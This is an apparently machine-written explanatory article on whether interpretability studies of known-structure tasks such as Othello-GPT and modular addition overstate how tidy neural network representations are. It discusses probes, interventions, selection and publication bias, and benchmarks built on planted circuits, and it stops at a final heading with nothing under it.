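# Do tasks with known structure bias interpretability toward tidy representations?

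## How interpretability works on tasks with a known answer

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. The network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs a prediction. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the predictions are good, but nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. Researchers try to work out that method from the weights and from the network's activity, the intermediate numbers each layer produces for a given input.

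Interpretability findings are hard to verify. If researchers report that a pattern of activity inside a chatbot represents irony, they have no known answer to check it against. Much of the field therefore works on known-structure tasks, whose rules and hidden variables the researcher can write down before looking inside the network. Typical examples are board games, modular arithmetic, calendars and maps. These tasks have a ground truth, a correct description researchers can check their findings against.

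Many of the cleanest results in interpretability come from tasks with a known answer, so networks may look orderly because researchers keep choosing orderly problems. Judging whether this is so requires some idea of how the research is done, and the usual place to start is a pair of studies on the board game Othello. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes them as "perhaps the most widely cited evidence" that language models form internal models of the world.

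### A board the network never sees

In Othello, two players take turns putting black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a list of the squares played and trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next square. The network, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The lists don't describe the board or the discs' colours, or state that C4 is next to C5.

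The sample list of moves in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* begins E3, D3, C4. At the start, black holds D4 and E5, and white holds D5 and E4. Black plays E3 and captures E4. White plays D3, which traps D4 against D5 and turns it white. Black then plays C4, which traps D4 against E4 and turns it black again. D4 has changed colour twice without appearing in the list. Its colour is a latent variable, a quantity that affects the data (here, by helping to determine which moves are legal next) without appearing in it directly.

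Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million synthetic games, which a program generated by picking legal moves at random, and another on about 140,000 championship games between people. After training on the synthetic games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised the games, they retrained it without any game that opens with C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on ordinary games was then 0.02%.

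A network that predicts well might be tracking the board, or it might be relying on a large collection of heuristics, narrow rules that each work on part of the task. To tell which, researchers have to look for a representation, a pattern of activity inside the network that carries information about something and that the network uses. They need separate tests to show that the pattern carries the information and that the network uses it.

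To test whether a network carries a variable, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads the variable from the network's activity. After every move, each layer of Othello-GPT holds 512 numbers, and an ordinary program can replay the same moves to produce the true board. A linear probe for the square D4 computes three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, which are its scores for black, white and empty. The highest score is the probe's reading. Li and colleagues trained such probes on 80% of their examples and tested them on the rest.

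The linear probes did badly, with error rates that never fell below 20%. Linear probes on an untrained network, with random weights, got 27 to 29% wrong, so training seemed to have added little. Nonlinear probes, which have a small extra layer of their own, got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, while nonlinear probes on the untrained network got more than 25% wrong. Even random weights preserve some trace of the move list, and a flexible enough probe could in principle work out the board from that trace, but the high error on the untrained network suggests that the trained network's low error came mostly from what it had learned.

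Testing whether the network uses the information the probe finds requires an intervention, which means changing the network's activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. In the three-move game, it is white's turn, and white can play B3, B5, F3 or F5. If D4 held a white disc instead of a black one, white could also play B4, F2, F4 and F6. The experimenter keeps the input moves the same, adjusts the activity until the probe reads D4 as white, and checks whether the network's top eight predictions match the eight moves that would then be legal.

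Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of this type. They counted an error for each illegal square the network predicted and each legal square it missed, judged against the altered board. The intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors per test to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The edited activity therefore steered the predictions even in positions unlike anything in the training data, which is hard to explain if the board reading were only a by-product.

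### Mine and yours

The network represented the Othello board and used that representation, but apparently in a form that no linear probe could read. This mattered beyond Othello because much of interpretability rests on the assumption that networks store features as directions, so that adding more of a certain vector to the activity changes the output as if the feature were more present.

The explanation was that researchers had asked about the wrong variable. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes neurons that fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2 when one player was on turn, and to the reverse when the other was. The network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to both, so colour itself is not very useful to it. The useful variable is whether a disc belongs to the player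 on turn or to the opponent.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the original network's weights but relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty". Linear probes had reached about 75% accuracy with the labels black, white and empty, and they reached 99.6% with the new ones. The gap arises because a disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so its code in the network changes sign with every move, and the two signs cancel out for a linear probe for "black". A nonlinear probe can combine ownership with whose turn it is, and Nanda guesses that the original probes had learned to do this.

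Interventions also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single vector at each layer. This produced an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the elaborate original procedure, while erasing a disc produced an average of 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same mine-and-yours code with linear probes, even in a one-layer Othello network.

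In both studies the researchers knew roughly what to look for. They could write a program that computes the board, so they had a label for every square after every move. The Gradient's account lists as a limitation that they assumed the form of the board and the rules of the game rather than discovering them from the network. Even with this help, the first choice of variable was wrong, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg take as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". But the known rules also made the mistake fixable, because there are a limited number of sensible ways to describe an Othello square and researchers can quickly test a new one against the true board.

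### Adding on a circle

The other standard case, modular addition, is smaller and has been analysed in more detail. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised these sums and failed on the others. After roughly 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

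By then the network had learned to represent numbers as angles, so sums wrapped around the circle automatically. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers by laying lengths end to end along a line.

The clock sum shows how it goes. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 sits at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network does not hold the angles themselves, however. It holds each number as a point on the circle, given by a cosine and a sine, and it combines two points with the school formulas for adding angles:

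cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which is the point at 60 degrees.

To turn the point into an answer, the network scores every candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. Here 2 o'clock gets the maximum score of 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, which is a thin margin. A second circle, on which every hour covers 150 degrees instead of 30, widens it. There 2 o'clock scores 1 again, while 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the two circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and its neighbours 0, and the best of the wrong answers (12 and 4) reach only 1. More circles widen the gap further. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A circle's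 frequency is the number of full turns made in counting from 0 to 113.

To test this account, they deleted each of the five frequencies in turn from the network's output, which made its predictions clearly worse. Deleting everything except those five reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer with the simple trigonometric formulas that describe them in this account, and accuracy stayed the same.

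Few findings in interpretability are this complete. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric mechanism in an image-generating network that does modular arithmetic with pictures. Other training settings can lead to different mechanisms, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. Nanda and colleagues also pointed out that they had studied a simple task that a single circuit solves, that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits on much harder problems.

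### What "tidy" means

People who call such findings tidy or clean may mean any of four things. A representation is decodable if a probe can read it on new cases. It is simple in shape if it takes a form such as a direction or a circle. It is unified if one mechanism serves all cases, and coherent if the network treats the same state the same way however that state came about. A representation can have some of these properties without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

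In an invented example, a lift serves floors 0 to 3 and starts at the bottom. A network reads lists of its movements ("up, up, down") and predicts which movement can come next. Suppose a probe decodes the current floor from the network's activity without a single mistake, but the network's predictions at the top rest on a heuristic: after three ups in a row, predict "down". The heuristic is never wrong when it applies, because three ups in a row always end on floor 3. But "up, up, down, up, up" ends there too. The probe decodes floor 3 after both lists, yet the network is not coherent, because it predicts "down" after the first and gives "up" an even chance after the second. If few test lists reach the top without three ups in a row, overall accuracy will hardly suffer, and neither the probe nor the accuracy score will reveal the problem.

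The modular addition network does well on all four counts, and a researcher can check every one of its 12,769 possible inputs. Othello-GPT is more mixed. Its internal board is decodable and, with the right labels, simple in shape, but its unity is doubtful. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network's predictions of legal moves are often correct at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, which suggests shortcuts that bypass the board. Yet flipping discs in the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted short logical rules about the board to individual neurons and got a good fit for 913 of the 2,048 in one layer. The role of the other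 neurons is less clear. Neither of the original Othello studies tested coherence directly, but Vafa, Chen and colleagues later proposed measures of it in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

The term "world model" needs the same care. In the weakest sense it means an internal representation from which one can recover the state of the process that generated the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put this formally. Let W be the world, and let α be the observation that turns it into input data. Let f₁ be the part of the network that computes the internal activity from that input. The network contains a world model M if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, and a simple description φ of the world in terms of M, such that

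φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Decoding the model from the network's activity gives the same result as computing it directly from the world. In Othello-GPT, φ is the program that replays the moves, and g is the probe.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. The world model must be learned, which rules out cases where an equally simple function could read M from the raw input. Part of the Othello result fails this condition, because a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name has appeared in the list. The colours of the pieces can't be read off so simply. The world model must also be emergent, meaning that M can't simply be the output the task requires. The last condition concerns whether the network's output causally depends on M. In the strictest version, the output depends only on M. Two histories with the same M must then produce the same predictions,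 so this version also guarantees coherence. The lift network would fail it. Li and colleagues think it may be attainable for synthetic tasks like modular addition, but is unlikely for ChatGPT.

### Where bias could come in

The worry that known-structure tasks make networks look too tidy is really several worries, and they don't all call for the same evidence.

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly, so a probe has a definite state to find. To study a game with hidden information, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a network on more than two million simulated poker hands and probed it much as others had probed Othello-GPT. Nonlinear probes identified the rank of a player's hand, which the visible cards determine, with about 98% accuracy. For the player's chance of winning, which depends on unseen cards, the probe's estimates correlated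 with the simulated odds at only 0.59. Poker's uncertainty may explain the weaker correlation, though the simulated odds used as labels were themselves estimates. Nanda also cautions that Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than its game requires, while language models always have less than they could use.

The training data can matter even when the task stays the same. The Othello network trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. The best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares for that network, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. When Li and colleagues mapped which squares drove each prediction, the random-game network relied almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship network also relied on many others. These differences might all arise because human games follow strategy and random games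 don't. But the random dataset was also well over a hundred times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of strategy from that of dataset size.

The choice of variable can also make a representation look more complicated or tidier than it is. Asking about black and white made a simple representation look complicated. Similarly, modular multiplication seemed for a while to involve a messier algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis. Earlier work had used the mathematical transform that suits addition, and with the one that suits multiplication, the same networks show a sparse and readable pattern. This is a good result, but it also shows that a researcher who knows a task's structure can keep changing coordinates until the picture is clean, which is hardly possible when nobody knows the structure.

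The interpretability method can also bias the results. A linear probe can find only linear codes, and a powerful probe may compute a variable itself instead of reading it from the network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, so the researcher doesn't have to name a variable in advance. But its training rewards short sums, so a short list of active features is partly a product of the tool. This sort of bias could appear on any task, structured or not, so replacing Othello with ordinary text would not remove it.

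Publication is the last way bias can enter. Researchers who fully reverse-engineer a network can publish the result, but three months of failing to understand one usually doesn't lead to a paper. If so, the published record has a selection effect, meaning that the cases people examine are not a fair sample of the cases they draw conclusions about. Every result in the record could be correct and the overall impression still wrong, and re-checking Othello-GPT would not reveal the problem.

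## The case that the choice of tasks distorts the picture

Some of the sharpest complaints about the choice of tasks come from inside the field. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper argues that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal method, often work on "cherrypicked models and tasks". He describes much of the branch's progress as "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

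In 2023 Casper trained two small networks on rules of his own and challenged other researchers to recover each rule from the network, so that they would not be choosing the tasks they studied. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn took on both challenges as a team.

The first network classified images of handwritten digits. Its rule gave the label 1 to images very close to or very far from one reference picture, and 0 to those in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network contained detectors and "anti-detectors" for the reference picture, and that images that activated either kind got the label 1. Casper counts this as a clear win for the field because nobody had selected the task for being easy to interpret.

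The second network was a one-layer transformer, like the one that learned modular addition, and it sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The correct labels came from an arbitrary rule that combined powers, square roots, a remainder and several cut-offs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network worked but did not recover the rule, and they argued that recovering it from the network was infeasible. Almost all the computation happened in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each possible input. Casper thought the network labelled each pair by interpolating from nearby examples and had no coherent algorithm.

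Casper worries that people who see only results like the modular addition circuit will conclude that networks generally discover compact programs, when many may do something closer to interpolation. Two puzzles are too few to show which is more common. They also complicate the link between known structure and tidiness, because Casper could write down both rules in full and only one led to a tidy mechanism. The other rule was irregular, and researchers who choose their own tasks are unlikely to pick one like it, so the critics' claim works better as a claim about simple, regular structure than about known structure.

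In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho, Casper and colleagues (2022) had already made a similar complaint. They call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They write that many papers showcase a method's most successful application, often in a toy model. This leads readers to overestimate the method and biases the field toward methods that can explain only simple processes. For example, a method that looks for one neuron per feature will do well on features that sit in one neuron but miss those spread across many. Räuker and colleagues want researchers to test their methods on tasks picked at random, or picked by someone trying to make the method fail. They cite several methods that work well on only a fraction of examples, but they don't count how many of the surveyed works cherry-picked.

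Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, list "oversimplified setups" among the reasons interpretability has had little practical effect. Many studies look at how a language model predicts a single next token (a word or part of a word), whereas people use these models to write long answers. Orgad and colleagues value such setups as controlled test beds but warn that the findings may not carry over.

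They also report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a large machine learning conference, had at least one reviewer who objected that the paper was not actionable enough. This means roughly that the paper did too little to guide decisions outside interpretability research. The figure doesn't measure how many papers used toy tasks or had results too tidy to be typical, because reviewers could raise this objection to a paper on a realistic task and not to one on a toy task.

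### The premises

These critics mostly ask whether interpretability is useful. To conclude that the choice of tasks makes networks look tidier than they are, one needs a longer argument, which has four premises:

1. Researchers choose tasks because they know the structure.
2. Networks form tidier representations on such tasks than on typical ones.
3. Researchers recognise tidy results more easily and publish them more often.
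4. Readers generalise from the published results to networks as a whole.

Few researchers would deny that they choose tasks with known structure. One standard task for language models is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to" with "Anna". The researchers who first traced how a small language model does this have said they picked the task largely because it is crisp and algorithmic, and that it probably gives a misleading idea of how easy interpretability is in general.

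This case depends mostly on the premise that tasks with known structure produce tidier representations. Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about whether simple tasks produce simple brain activity. The premise is plausible for networks because a short, exact rule gives training a compact solution to find, while a network that judges whether a joke is funny may have to combine thousands of weak cues. But it is hard to test, because nobody knows what a tidy mechanism for a typical task would look like. Modular multiplication looked messy until someone analysed it with the right transform. If ordinary abilities look messy for the same reason, the published sample is still skewed, as the critics say, but the networks are tidier than they think.

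Known structure also helps researchers recognise a tidy result, as it did with the relabelled Othello board. When probes fail on an open-ended task, researchers can't easily tell whether they guessed the wrong structure or the network's representations are messy, and they have little to write up.

Researchers often caution readers against generalising from their results, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition. But a reader who sees one clean result after another may still get the impression that representations are usually tidy, even if no single paper makes that claim.

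### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a network has 1,000 abilities, and researchers can write down the structure of 100 of them. Suppose also that the network uses tidy mechanisms for 80% of those 100 and 10% of the other 900. Researchers who studied only the 100 would find tidy mechanisms 80% of the time, but the true share is 170 out of 1,000, or 17%.

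Researchers now run 1,000 studies, returning to popular abilities many times, and in 90% of the studies they choose an ability from the 100. They publish every tidy result but only half of the untidy ones.

| Studies | Tidy results | Untidy results | Untidy results in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 on abilities with known structure | 720 | 180 | 90 |
| 100 on other abilities | 10 | 90 | 45 |
| All 1,000 | 730 | 270 | 135 |

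Task choice alone raises the share of tidy results from 17% to 73%. The publication filter then halves the number of untidy results, leaving 730 tidy results and 135 untidy ones, which raises the share to about 84%. Most of the distortion comes from task choice. If researchers picked abilities at random and untidy results were still published half as often, only 29% of published results would be tidy.

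We can also infer very little about the true share from the published one. Suppose tidy mechanisms serve 60% of the other 900 abilities instead of 10%. The true share is then 62%, more than three times as high, but the published share rises only from 84% to 88%. If tidy mechanisms were as common among the 900 as among the 100, picking from the 100 would cause no distortion.

Counting the published results by type of task would help a good deal in telling which of these worlds we live in. In the original version, 10 of the 55 published studies on the other abilities (18%) report a tidy mechanism, which is not far from the true 10%. In the version where the true share is 60%, the same count gives 75%.

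All 730 tidy results in the example are correct. The critics' argument therefore differs from the complaint that some interpretability findings are false. That complaint covers the failures collected in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), in which standard methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. A fairer choice of tasks would not fix those failures.

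*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems: findings that don't generalise and causal claims that go beyond the evidence. Suppose researchers switch off a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that they believe carries out some behaviour, and the behaviour changes on the prompts they tested. They have shown an effect on those prompts, but not that they have found the mechanism for the behaviour. If they claim they have, further experiments on the same network can show that the claim is too strong, but such experiments would not reveal a skewed choice of tasks.

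### Which tasks researchers choose

No one seems to have systematically counted the tasks that interpretability researchers study. Sawant and Krejčí's review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), records each work's architecture, technique, code availability and model size, but not its task.

Lists of standard tasks give a rough idea of what the field studies. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper on evaluating interpretability research, has a set of well-known results to replicate. The tasks include predicting indirect objects, completing acronyms, choosing a year later than a given one, filling in argument names in code documentation, and modular addition. A short rule gives the right answer in each of these, as the critics would expect. But a replication set needs results that others can check, so this one may lean further toward rule-like tasks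 than the field does.

The nearest thing to a count of the tasks researchers choose covers only syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformer language models and found the coverage "severely imbalanced". Most of the work deals with formal matters such as parts of speech and agreement (whether a verb matches its subject), which are "relatively easy to get at with current NLP tools". Phenomena that also depend on meaning, such as negation and ellipsis, get much less attention.

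Most of the results are positive. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, and 79% of 140 mechanistic papers reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues think publication bias may explain part of this. (That these figures lie close to the 84% in the invented example is a coincidence.)

The same review contains some evidence against the critics. If easier phenomena gave tidier results, studies of them should succeed more often. Graichen and colleagues saw no clear differences in success between phenomena, in either the probing or the mechanistic studies, even though the models performed better on some phenomena than on others. On a standard English test, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for most phenomena tied to meaning.

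This is a problem for the premise that easy tasks look tidier, but a limited one. A probing study counted as a success if the probe recovered the information, which shows only that the information was decodable. The representations may still have differed in shape, unity or coherence. Also, few mechanistic studies examine the phenomena tied to meaning, so the comparison is weakest where the critics would most expect a difference.

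Researchers can also select for tidiness within a task through the examples they write. In circuit studies, they usually build one dataset for a task and treat the circuit they find as the mechanism for the whole task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this practice on 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, sequence completion and entity binding (keeping track of what belongs with what). A circuit found on one variant also accounted for the model's behaviour on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. A mechanism can therefore look unified because the researcher wrote all the prompts to one pattern.

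In some pairs, neither variant's circuit explained the other variant. This never happened in arithmetic or sequence completion, arguably the most rule-like of the four tasks. That fits the idea that regular structure goes with unified mechanisms. But those two tasks accounted for only eight of the 32 variants, so there were fewer chances for it to happen.

### What stays unpublished

There is even less evidence about unpublished failures in interpretability. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers seldom publish negative results because reviewers reject them, writing them up takes time from other work, and few people cite them. Orgad and colleagues add that interpretability papers can be accepted for the novelty of their method alone, in a field without agreed standards of success. These accounts of the incentives are plausible, but they don't show how many projects researchers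 have abandoned because the network looked messy.

Other fields have better figures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology between ordinary papers and Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the result. Positive results made up 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. If unpublished negative results explained the whole gap, a negative result would have been about 30 times less likely to be published than a positive one, and the "half as often" in the invented example would greatly understate the bias. The real factor is probably smaller, since psychologists may use Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, and flexible analysis can turn a negative result into a positive one.

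The same paper cites a case closer to AI, from a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods in 93% of the articles, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines, so this literature had both a skewed record and doubtful findings.

At least one interpretability project has a full record of its failures. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about geometric structure in networks trained on gene activity, a domain where nobody can write down the full rules. Thirty were variations in method. Of the other 111, about 27 passed the main control, 21 were unclear and 63 were clearly negative. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest control.

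One positive finding was that the network arranges genes in loops. The loops stood out from shuffled data in all 12 layers for two of the three sets of tissue data, and in 11 layers for the third. They vanished when Kendiukhov used a control that scrambled which genes were neighbours but kept the number of neighbours the same. A paper on the loops with only the first control would have described a tidy structure in a messy domain, and a paper on only the 27 positive results would have described a very orderly network. Even the full record may be too favourable, because the AI system built on its early successes and dropped failed lines of enquiry.

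## The case for working where the answer is known

Kendiukhov could reject the gene loops with a stricter control, but had no correct answer to check the surviving findings against. Researchers who defend known-structure tasks start from this problem. They argue that nobody should trust a method to find an unknown answer if it can't recover a known one.

### Treating a chip like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience in this way. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Engineers understand this chip at every level, and an earlier project had photographed it and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors. In place of an animal's behaviours, Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and recorded the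 chip as it started each one.

Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but these transistors do small, general jobs, such as helping to add two bits, so it would be wrong to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

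Other methods were no more reliable. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of them is directly involved in setting it. A statistical test of which parts influence which found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity during Space Invaders to six components, some of them closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and were decodable in the sense used for Othello-GPT, but knowing that a chip has a clock does little to explain how it computes.

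A chip designed by a small team is a poor stand-in for a brain, and Jonas and Kording urge caution about generalising from one to the other. They say they used the methods naively, so a skilled analyst might have got further. Their study also offers some support for simple tasks, because they think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, instead of starting a whole game.

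Interpretability researchers rely on methods closely related to these. They switch off parts of a network, look for what individual neurons respond to, and compress activity into a few dimensions. In most of machine learning, a bad idea soon gets a low score on a public benchmark. No such benchmark measures whether researchers have understood a network, so an attractive but wrong account can survive until someone thinks of a harder test.

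A test like the one on the chip requires a known mechanism as well as a known task. With Othello-GPT, researchers know the true board after every move, but they don't know how the network arrives at its predictions. To know the mechanism, they have to build it into the network.

### Building the answer in

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, do this with a compiler, which turns a short program that people can read into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs computes, at each position in a string, what share of the symbols so far are x. For the string "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works in six steps:

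1. It draws the program as a graph. Here the symbols feed a variable that marks every x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and that variable feeds the running share.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the alphabet and the maximum length of the string are fixed.
3. It translates each operation into a part of a transformer. Marking the x's involves one position at a time, so it becomes a feed-forward block. Averaging the marks moves information between positions, so it becomes an attention head.
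4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the activity that passes from layer to layer.
6. It writes out the weights.

The finished network has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the answer. Because the network is not trained, researchers know exactly what every part does.

They also get a very odd network, in which most weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a step that compresses the activity into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate too, but its layers no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the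 same way, was only about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could be sorted into, and the compressed version had apparently switched to a single numerical scale. Even after this limited training, the known structure was a slightly wrong description of the network.

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train ordinary-looking networks to follow a given mechanism. Suppose the mechanism adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third, and the researchers have chosen one attention head to hold the first sum. They run the network on 2, 3 and 4, but replace that head's activity with its activity from a run on 10, 20 and 30. If the head holds the first sum, it now carries 30 instead of 5, so the network should answer 34, and training penalises any other answer.

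This still lets parts of the network with no assigned job do some of the computation, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activity of those parts and penalised any change in the answer. They trained their networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

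### What the planted circuits revealed

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. One, ACDC, tests a network's connections by intervening on them. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which parts it can mask without harming performance. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. On the planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better, and its score beat a randomly chosen score for subnetwork probing about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Its basic form did badly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

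Planting a known answer may have affected this ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. Such small gradients could have put the gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, ran a larger comparison on four ordinary language models and on one network with a planted circuit. For the planted circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. For the ordinary models nobody knows the true circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measured how far a circuit's behaviour on its own departs from the full model's, over a range of circuit sizes. A perfect match scores 0. These are some of the results for indirect object identification:

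| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Averaged gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Averaged gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Information flow routes, a method that compares what one part of the model writes with what the next part reads, tied with one of the gradient methods on the planted circuit. On Qwen 2.5, it did only slightly better than chance, while the gradient method was close to perfect. A good score on a planted circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a language model like Qwen 2.5.

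Exact edge patching gave a stranger result. It measures the effect of each connection directly, while the gradient methods only estimate it, yet it did worse than chance on the planted circuit and had the best score on GPT-2. The planted circuit may be atypical. But a set of connections can also reproduce a model's behaviour without being the mechanism the model uses, and nobody could tell if this happened on GPT-2, because its true mechanism isn't known. Mueller and colleagues offer two other explanations: they ran this slow method on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several.

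*MIB* also shows that knowing the task may reveal little about the mechanism. In one test, Mueller and colleagues looked for the "carry the one" step inside language models. They ran a model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replaced the features that supposedly hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, which doesn't need one. If the model adds as schoolchildren do, it should then answer 32. Even at the best layer, the best method produced the predicted answers only 66% of the time in Llama 3.1 and 46% in Gemma 2, so these models may not add the way people do.

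When researchers can't plant an answer, they sometimes use published explanations as the answer key. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that runs its own experiments on the parts of a circuit and describes what each part does. They compared its descriptions with those of human researchers for six published analyses. The agent seemed competitive, but the human descriptions were an unreliable standard. For example, researchers had called one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. That label overstated how consistently the head behaves this way. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

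Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could also recite one of the circuits from memory, including the positions of individual heads. It wasn't relying on memory alone, because its accuracy on that circuit fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues added enough noise to the experimental results. A newly planted mechanism would still avoid both problems, since its builders know what each part does and no model can have been trained on a description of it yet.

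Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require a known answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The human researchers' groupings did better on this check than random ones in all five cases tested.

### Planting a mess

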